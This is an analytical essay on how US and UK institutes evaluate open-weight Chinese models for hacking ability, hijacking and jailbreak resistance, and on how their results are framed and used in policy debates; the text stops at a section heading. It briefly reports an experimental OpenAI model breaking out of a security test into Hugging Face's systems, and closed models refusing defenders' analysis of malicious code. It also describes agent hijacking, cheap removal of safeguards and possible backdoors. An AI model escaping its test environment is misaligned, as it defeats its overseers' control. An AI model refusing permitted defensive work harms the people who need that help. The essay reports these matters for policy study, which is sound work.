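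In May 2026 Axios reported that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so its release reduced Anthropic's lead without giving everyone an unfiltered copy. A better warning is that, according to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's closed frontier models in 2027.

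If the lag fell to zero, defenders and attackers would get each new ability at the same time. A developer can give defenders some time to prepare by releasing a model in stages. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. The two weeks between announcement and release are enough to fix an urgent flaw but not to rebuild a weak network.

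### Evidence of misuse

The firmest evidence of harm from open weights concerns image generators. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These models add to the harm that existing tools already allowed. Photoshop had long let people fake sexual images, but a specially adapted image model makes it much easier for people without skill, as Kapoor and colleagues explain. Many such models run on a laptop or phone, where no company can filter the results.

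These findings show that open weights can add serious harm, but CAISI and AISI evaluate language models, and the evidence on hacking with them is much weaker. NTIA wrote that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details. Kapoor and colleagues found dark web advertisements for automated hacking tools but could not tell whether the tools used open models. The NCSC forecasts that it is almost certain that most groups other than the most capable states will focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models, but it does not separate the contribution of open models from that of closed ones.

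A shortage of confirmed cases of misuse is only weak evidence that open-weight models are safe. Murray and colleagues cite examples from 2025 of AI giving attackers meaningful help, and one of their sources is Anthropic, which can monitor how customers use its closed models. Z.ai cannot monitor an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals use open ones just as often. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on similar closed services and modified models on public websites. It would also help if companies that suffer attacks shared incident reports.

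### What defenders gain

Defenders have gained from open weights in at least one serious incident. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then used a Chinese open-weight model. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark result because a real victim needed the model after closed alternatives had failed. But it is only one case, and it does not show how much the open model sped up the investigation.

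The incident also casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools. Even if a closed model is more capable than any open one, strict filters can make it useless to a defender who has to handle malicious code. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access for defensive research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

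NTIA points to more routine benefits. Researchers have adapted open models to detect intrusions, and defenders can imitate attackers more accurately if they use the same models.

The defensive benefits of a release should also be measured against what defenders could use without it. A closed model that worked without filters for verified security teams could have helped Hugging Face without giving criminals the same tool, although a company under attack may not have time to apply for access. If a release adds no danger because attackers can already download a comparable model, it also adds little protection, because defenders can download that model too. A developer who claims that a more capable model greatly helps defenders should expect it to give attackers something new as well.

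## How results are worded and announced

CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek is 69 pages long, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). NIST's announcement of the study takes a few minutes to read and probably reached far more people. The announcement's title includes a verdict, that the evaluation "Finds Shortcomings and Risks".

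### From the DeepSeek report to the announcement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, used the strongest language. In NIST's announcement, he called the study "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". He added that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mandate uses "adversary" for systems from rival countries, so the word describes where a model comes from. In an announcement about security flaws, however, a reader could easily take it to describe how the model behaves.

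CAISI was much more modest in the report itself. MeriTalk quotes the report's disclaimer that including a model implies no endorsement and no "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and called the results preliminary. NIST left these caveats out of the announcement.

The disclaimer about superiority is hard to take literally, because GPT-5 solved more hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1 in the study, which shows that it is better at those tasks. NIST often attaches similar wording to publications that name commercial products, and CAISI may only have meant that it was not advising anyone to buy GPT-5. The admission about methods matters more, because it affects how far a reader should trust the numbers, and the announcement could have included it in one sentence.

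NIST wrote that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, but began the next sentence with "Despite these risks", as if the study had established them. Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick wrote on X, without any hedge, that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security".

The announcement also made CAISI's work look less careful than it was. As Hartford complained, it gives no method for the claim about cost. But according to Daily Security Review, CAISI explained in the report why it had compared DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model, and acknowledged the comparison's limits. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the smaller model as GPT-5 mini. Hartford says he was analysing the report, but his complaint is fair only to the announcement.

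### Testing the "hit piece" charge

Hartford's phrase "political hit piece" could mean that NIST announced something untrue, that it chose which true results to emphasise, or that it drew conclusions the results cannot support. He largely accepts NIST's measurements, and a slanted announcement would not make them false.

NIST's claim that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in adoption is probably true, but NIST was wrong to announce it without the evidence. It looks like the most doubtful of NIST's findings because NIST also announced that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. Both can be true if DeepSeek started from a low level. NIST gave no American figure for comparison, but CAISI published enough in December to work one out. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had in its own first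 month, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had about twice as many as R1, or more. Downloads are a crude measure of adoption, since one company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

Selective emphasis is easier to find. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, wrote that DeepSeek's models performed "nearly at parity" with American ones on science and mathematics. NIST's announcement doesn't mention this, although it notes that the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking. "Nearly at parity" is generous for mathematics. In the scores CAISI published in December, GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by 91.9% to 77.6% on the OTIS-AIME mathematics problems, compared with 89.8% to 89.0% on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

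NIST also left out how fast DeepSeek was improving, which seems a more serious omission. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, R1 solved 25.4% of the problems and V3.1, released about seven months later, solved 54.8%. An official who wants to know how long the American lead will last needs that trend at least as much as the size of the lead.

NIST did not always choose the figures most damaging to DeepSeek, though. It announced that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software and hacking, when it could have cited a larger gap. Daily Security Review gives a range of 20% to 80%, and on the Cybench hacking puzzles, GPT-5's score of 73.5% was 84% higher than V3.1's 40.0%.

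Lutnick's sentence about "foreign AI" is the clearest unsupported inference. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is little evidence about other Chinese developers and none about French ones. He also treated the models' weakness as evidence of danger, but a model that is far worse at hacking is less useful to criminals than a leading one. And a foreign supplier cannot change or withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded.

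The hijacking results do support a narrower warning, that letting a DeepSeek agent read company email without extra protection is riskier than giving the same access to the leading American models in the study. The warning doesn't extend to foreign models in general, since none of CAISI's public hijacking attacks later worked on GLM-5.2. "Hit piece" reasonably describes Lutnick's statement, but it doesn't describe the tests well.

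### What reporters did with the caveats

Several accounts of the study were less accurate than the announcement:

| Subject | NIST's announcement | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Shortcomings "may pose a risk" | Axios: the models "pose risks to national security" |
| Performance | Best American model ahead on "almost every benchmark" | Tom's Hardware: OpenAI and Anthropic ahead "in all tests" |
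| Cost | One American model costs 35% less | MeriTalk: DeepSeek's models cost 35% more |
| Hijacking | Agents followed an attacker's instructions against their users | FDD: models complied with "malicious user queries" |

NIST had compared the best American model with the best DeepSeek model. Tom's Hardware changed "almost every" to "all" and also turned the comparison into a claim about two companies. One of them, OpenAI, makes gpt-oss, which DeepSeek V3.1 beat on most of the benchmarks CAISI listed in December.

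MeriTalk's error happened to favour DeepSeek, because it understated how much more DeepSeek's model costs. If the American model costs $65 and DeepSeek's costs $100, the American model is 35% cheaper, but DeepSeek's is 54% more expensive. FDD's wording conflates the hijacking test with the jailbreak test, and so presents the victim of a hijacking as the attacker.

Coverage could also put back what NIST had left out. MeriTalk printed the disclaimers, and FDD reported the good results in science and mathematics.

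### An evaluator that also promotes American industry

In the same announcement, NIST described CAISI as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI also partners with the developers whose models serve as the American comparison. Axios reported in May 2026 that the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. CAISI therefore has a reason to want American models to do well, and it needs their developers' goodwill to test unreleased models.

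Outside testers have found similar scores for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the double role seems less likely to distort the measurements than to affect choices outsiders cannot check, such as which finding to put first and which results to leave unpublished.

Support from Congress adds to the pressure. In *CAISI Letter*, an appeal to two White House officials, the Republican senator Budd (2026) praises the centre for comparing Chinese and American models "in a public fashion" and writes that its work on DeepSeek helps businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". An agency whose supporters value it for this work would find it awkward to report that a Chinese model was safer.

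Budd wrote because CAISI seemed to be losing its ability to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. The article relies on unnamed sources quoted in the Wall Street Journal. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment about five weeks later, so either the pause had ended or it did not cover Chinese models.

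The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Mitchell reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked Lutnick why. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". Hartford had earlier objected that the political test covered only Chinese bias. Neither Hartford nor Khanna could tell whether the evaluators had dropped the test for technical reasons or because their superiors had told them to.

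To be independent, CAISI would have to be free of both the duty to promote American companies and direction by politicians. The proposals that Transformer describes deal with only part of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's present role into law, which would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore. But it would largely preserve that role, so CAISI would probably still both test models and promote American companies. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, to the Department of Energy, State or War. That would put some distance between the tests and trade promotion, though the State and War departments have their own reasons to present Chinese technology as a threat.

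A simpler reform would let the evaluators decide what to publish and how to word it, and let the Secretary comment separately. The evaluators would also need a rule, set in advance, for which completed comparisons they publish, with exceptions for details that would help attackers. Otherwise officials could still suppress results they disliked. CAISI could start by stating who approves its reports. Its GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited the text between completion and publication. The edit may have been routine, but readers can't tell who else saw the draft or what else changed.

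### Plainer reports after 2025

The style had changed by December 2025. CAISI gave its next report the neutral title *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and included no statement from Lutnick. It called the model "highly censored in Chinese" and, in the next sentence, "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic. The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has a similar title, and its key findings include the model's lower cost as well as the eight-month lag.

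At least some of the coverage reported that result. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* has the lag in its headline but also gives the full range of the cost results.

By July 2026 CAISI was hedging much more. It wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". Each section of the assessment begins with a table that has separate rows for CAISI's judgement, CAISI's results and the developer's published results, so readers can see where CAISI and the developer disagree.

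CAISI hedges its findings unevenly, and it never gives a numerical probability when it writes "probably". Its summary says that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, which is very cautious given that the model resisted every public attack. Yet CAISI stated without qualification that the model "refuses to answer malicious cyber queries", when its own results show that GLM-5.2 refused most of them. On hijacking, the summary is also more cautious than the body of the assessment, which extends the comparison to open-weight models in general. In 2025, the shorter text had made stronger claims than the longer one.

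NIST announced the GLM-5.2 assessment by reproducing this summary almost word for word, again without a statement from Lutnick. But after the Kimi K3 assessment came out later that month, he still used its results in a post, saying that the model remained behind America's leading ones and crediting American innovators. Keeping such remarks out of the agency's own text is an improvement because readers can quote the findings without the politics.

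No public evidence shows that criticism from Hartford or anyone else caused the change. New leadership doesn't explain it well, since the plainer style appeared four months before Burns and Fall arrived and continued after Fall left. The first study may have been treated unusually because it was the first product of the AI Action Plan. Some of the kinder wording also reflects better models. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, which R1-0528 had not done, and CAISI credited it for that.

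### Britain's framing and the joint report

UK AISI never mentioned China in its July 2026 comparison, writing instead about open and closed models. It described the benefits of open weights before the risks and returned to those benefits in its conclusion. It warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability. CAISI, by contrast, drew its main chart of GLM-5.2 as a race between American and Chinese models.

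AISI's focus on network defenders, for whom a model's nationality matters little, is a likelier reason for the British tone than greater distance from government. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

Open-source developers may prefer AISI's framing to CAISI's because it acknowledges the value of their work, but it could lead to more restrictions on them. AISI wrote that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That applies to an American or French developer as much as to Z.ai, whereas CAISI's warnings are about Chinese models.

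When UK AISI and CAISI wrote together about Kimi K3, they used the American framing. Their text on NIST's website includes a chart of American and Chinese models but doesn't discuss the benefits of openness. They put "preliminary" in the title and explained how the simulated network differed from a real one. But their opening list of findings stresses that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models and omits that it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. That result appears only near the end, although it is probably what a network defender most needs to know.

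Reporters could therefore emphasize either Kimi K3's overall lag or its one success. The Decoder wrote in its headline that Kimi K3 trailed American models "by a wide margin". TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the success, but noted that the model needed initial access to a weakly defended network. It also explained that the later steps of the attack take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so an average of 17 steps out of 32 means Kimi K3 usually completed less than half of the work. Both headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw only The Decoder's would have been reassured, while one who saw only TechInformed's would have been alarmed.

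## What the results are used to argue for in law and policy

On 24 July 2026, the day after UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a group of technology companies released an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees cited later evaluations in a report that called for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. But both the companies and the chairs want the government to help Americans build better open-weight models.

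### The July 2026 letter

The list of signatories grew quickly, though Anthropic did not sign. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the biggest absentees. Later the same day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. Google had joined by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that carries the letter, puts the total at more than 270 by 3 August.

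OpenAI signed the letter even though, two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI also publishes open weights, and its spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness".

Much of the letter is about economics. According to the letter, open weights let a business use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading model only when it needs one. They increase competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers. They also give customers control over their own data and keep them from being locked into one supplier.

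On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

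The signatories cite no government evaluation. Their economic arguments hardly depend on one, because a company benefits from controlling its own copy of a model whatever the model scores. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on most tests does support those arguments, though. Their security arguments depend more on evidence. Closed models refused to analyse malicious code for Hugging Face, which supports the claim about defenders. The order that made Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos supports the claim about single points of failure, because one government decision cut off every foreign user.

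The letter's weakest point is its request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product the maker can withdraw, but nobody can recall published weights once the harm has been demonstrated. Government hacking tests are an attempt to get the evidence earlier. The signatories do not oppose testing, and they ask the government to invest in shared evaluation frameworks.

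### Who signed and what they stand to gain

Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Other signatories, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, earn money by hosting open models. DoorDash, which runs Chinese models, also signed, as did CrowdStrike and Cisco. Researchers at CrowdStrike and Cisco published some of the most critical findings about open-weight models, so a company can support open weights while acknowledging their weaknesses.

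Closed developers would also benefit financially if the government made it harder to release open models. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who call this regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors. Both sides have commercial interests, so the signatories' motives are a poor guide to whether they are right.

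Some supporters have less of a commercial stake. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own models, signed the letter, as did Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), an independent developer, interprets the letter in *Open letters about AI development* as an attempt to prevent limits on open weights imposed over "safety" concerns, and thinks the worry is reasonable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones. These supporters defend access to models but do not address Hartford's complaints about how CAISI tests them.

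### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position three days after the letter. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and writes that barring American businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control.

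He disagrees with them about security. He doubts that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but producing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei attributes to the signatories the claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. They wrote only that openness "may be" an important path to safety and that defenders need comparable models. But they need something close to the stronger claim to oppose restrictions on security grounds, because defenders' need for a model would not be a good reason to publish it if the release helped attackers far more than defenders.

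### The House chairmen's report

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, published their findings on 20 November 2026. Among other questions, they examined whether American companies must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

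The lawmakers' evidence on adoption comes largely from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

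Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek trailed American models in adoption. The two findings measure different things, but together they suggest that Chinese models have become much more common in American products.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A company can download an AI model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, as with Composer 2, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that this could make models harder to trace than the equipment was.

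DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops cooperating. A company is more likely to depend on the developer for the next version, because if it has built its products around that developer's models, it may have to accept new terms to upgrade. Kimi K3's licence already requires some companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

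The chairmen also warn that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. They cite research with results like those of CrowdStrike's experiment, in which politically sensitive prompts led to less secure code. This research is good evidence that a model can have an unexpected flaw, but weaker evidence that the flaw serves a hidden purpose.

Their account of the growing danger relies most on government hacking tests. They cite NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and an American developer's finding that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But by their own account, Mythos Preview came only five months before GLM-5.3, which is within the four to seven months that UK AISI had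 estimated in July. The gap had changed little, but an ability Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release was now free to download.

Bot Mutiny also reports that someone could reduce the same model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Vonk's figure for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards was lower, about $1,200, and a criminal group could afford either amount.

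The chairmen also describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. These breaches are more direct evidence of misuse than a simulated attack. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, so the attacker may not have needed downloadable weights.

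Smalley (2026) describes the 12 recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems as well as contracts, with a narrow waiver process.

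The proposed American initiative is close to what the July signatories asked for, which included shared training data and computing power for startups and researchers. The ATOM Project, a campaign for open American models, wrote in November 2025 that the United States and China each had roughly 20 developers of high-quality open models, but that many of the American ones published smaller models under more restrictive licences. The chairmen report that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking. If the ATOM Project is right, the problem is less a shortage of developers than a shortage of large models that companies can use freely.

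### Chinese origin and open weights

The arguments for restrictions combine worries about who made a model with worries about whether anyone can download it. Each worry calls for a different remedy:

| Concern | What it depends on | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Using the developer's own app or API | Bar the service, or run the weights elsewhere |
| Answers repeat official Chinese positions | How the developer trained the model | Tests in several languages, disclosure to buyers |
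| The model contains a backdoor | Whether the buyer can trust the developer | Limits on sensitive uses, scans, a bill of materials |
| Criminals use the model for attacks | The model's abilities and its public weights | Tests before release, staged release, repairs to software |
| Businesses depend on Chinese suppliers | Price and a lack of alternatives | Support for other open-weight models |
| The developer copied a closed model | The developer's conduct | Sanctions, enforcement of contracts |

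A rule on federal contracts can reduce the risk of propaganda, insecure code or a backdoor in government work but, as Amodei's argument implies, it cannot keep GLM-5.3 from criminals. A limit on releasing dangerous weights might do that, but it would have to cover American developers too.

In practice, the two kinds of restriction overlap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that there is "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". If Congress barred every American business from using Chinese models, companies that want to run a strong model on their own machines would lose most of their choices, even though the law didn't restrict open weights. The chairmen's proposals are narrower because they concern government work and high-risk infrastructure.

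A government can ban a product because of its origin without a benchmark result. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives the example of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, whose products the Commerce Department prohibited in 2024. The department based the ban on the software's privileged access to users' computers and the risk that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, rather than on the quality of the software.

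The same reasoning fits DeepSeek's app better than it fits downloaded weights. Antivirus software receives constant updates from its maker, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot change the user's copy, so any hidden behaviour would have to be in the weights when the user downloads them.

That possibility leads to disagreement about what tests can achieve. If evaluators cannot reliably find a backdoor, a Chinese model that passes every test might still be unsafe for a weapons system, and a government could reasonably base its decision on the developer's legal obligations instead. Test results are more useful for customer service at Airbnb, because evaluators can measure the likely problems, such as hijacking and false answers. A ban on all Chinese models would treat R1-0528, which attackers hijacked easily, the same as GLM-5.2, which resisted every public attack CAISI tried.

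### Official assessments within 72 hours

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. The proposal is Remler's own, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. The assessments would cover at least seven developers and repeat the hijacking, jailbreak and censorship tests from CAISI's 2025 reports. Officials would receive any classified findings within 96 hours. Remler asks Congress for $10 million to $20 million a year to fund CAISI's work on Chinese models.

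Speed matters because companies start building with a new model as soon as it comes out. When Remler wrote in June 2026, the department had published three assessments, all weeks or months after the models' release. He argues that even a preliminary assessment would be better than none. He also wants evaluators to focus on what Chinese models can do, since a model that can carry out a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better at it.

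UK AISI and CAISI came fairly close to this timetable in July, when they published their Kimi K3 findings a week after Moonshot AI opened the model to users. CAISI took longer with GLM-5.2, finishing its assessment 22 days after the release, and NIST published it nine days later. Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, blames delays on slow decisions by the Commerce Department's leaders. He writes that he saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then went unpublished for months. With GLM-5.2, though, more than two-thirds of the wait came before CAISI had finished.

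A deadline of three days would make mistakes more likely, such as the faulty set-up that at first caused Japan's AI Safety Institute to miss most of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. CAISI could reduce this risk by first reproducing one of the developer's results on an agent task, and it could label the first version as preliminary. Three days would leave almost no time to show the developer a draft, so a quick way to submit corrections afterwards would matter more.

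The 72-hour rule would cover only Chinese models. Remler defends this focus by pointing out that American developers publish extensive documentation and submit to outside testing, while evaluators have often ignored Chinese systems. That is a fair reason to test Chinese models more, but a hospital preparing for attacks needs the same warning about an American open-weight model with the same abilities. Applying the rule to any open-weight release above a certain level of ability would provide that warning and address much of the complaint about selective testing.

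In a later Just Security article, Remler proposes standards that any model could pass or fail, American or foreign, open or closed. But he also writes that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing, although nobody has set the thresholds yet and GLM-5.2 had mixed results. He adds that CAISI found Chinese models' alignment with the Communist Party "deepening with every new Chinese model". CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 included no political test, so neither supports that claim.

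### How European law treats open models

The European Union's AI Act makes some allowances for open models, but most of them don't apply to the most capable models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

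The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models, wherever the developer is based.

A common rule of thumb shows where the line falls. Training takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token it learns from:

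training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek V3, which uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, about a third of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but the presumption alone would not have covered the V3-based models in CAISI's first study.

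The threshold is easy to apply and does not depend on nationality. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A model trained efficiently, or on a stronger model's answers, may become dangerously good at hacking with less computing. Tests like those of UK AISI and CAISI could show regulators which models below the threshold need attention.

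A developer that requires large customers to negotiate separate terms, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3, probably does not meet the licence condition for the exemption, even though anyone can download the weights. The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but such an order could not retrieve the copies people already have.

### American measures and proposals

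American policy is less settled. *Beyond the Binary* compares the rules in several jurisdictions and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly. The White House's voluntary review framework of August 2026 excludes open models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the government had still not published the framework.

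The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Axios reports that the administration had considered several ways to limit them. One was an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to add more developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Z.ai was already on that list when CAISI downloaded its GLM-5.2 model from Hugging Face, so a listing alone does not keep a company's weights out of the United States.

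Several proposals in Congress are aimed at Chinese developers. MeriTalk reports that the No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies with ties to foreign adversaries unless the agencies first obtained approval. Because the restriction depends on a developer's foreign ties, it would apply to closed Chinese models as well as open ones.

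The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A House committee advanced it in April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would require the government to list those responsible for extracting American models' abilities and authorise sanctions against them. It targets extraction and does not restrict open release. The July signatories could accept much of it, since they ask only that lawmakers distinguish unlawful copying from ordinary distillation, which many developers use. But some advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in effect restrict independently built open-weight models.

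In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Helping American developers is a reasonable way to reduce dependence on Chinese models. But if officials publicised only the Chinese models' weaknesses, buyers could easily assume that American open-weight models were safe. Testing both and publishing all the results would serve buyers better and still let good American models stand out.

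Some lawmakers are more worried about closed models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to a major AI bill after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The incident supports the July signatories' point that closed models can also fail badly, but it doesn't reduce the risk from dangerous open-weight models.

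### Testing before the weights go out

Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities. Evaluators would test for cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks before release. Each model's results would then determine whether opening its weights adds too much danger. An essay in Tech Policy Press similarly argues from product safety that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

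This approach would be fairer to open-weight developers than a ban, because a model that passed could be released without restrictions. It would also be fairer to the public than the White House framework, which leaves out irreversible releases. OpenAI has shown that such testing is possible by retraining gpt-oss to simulate an attacker before publishing the weights. It later signed the July letter. Smaller companies would need either the exemption or free government testing.

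The rules would have to define failure in advance and specify what a developer could do after failing, such as retraining the model, publishing a weaker version or offering the strong one only as a service.

The timing of tests should also differ between open-weight and closed models. Axios reports that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. Regular testing suits a closed model because the developer can act on a bad result. For an open-weight model, later tests can still warn defenders, but only a test before release can help prevent attackers from getting the weights.

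Enforcement is harder when the developer is abroad. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models into the American market only if they pass the tests. That would influence developers who want American customers and bind cloud companies that host the models. It would not stop someone in another country from downloading the weights and using them to attack an American company. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

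### Staged release

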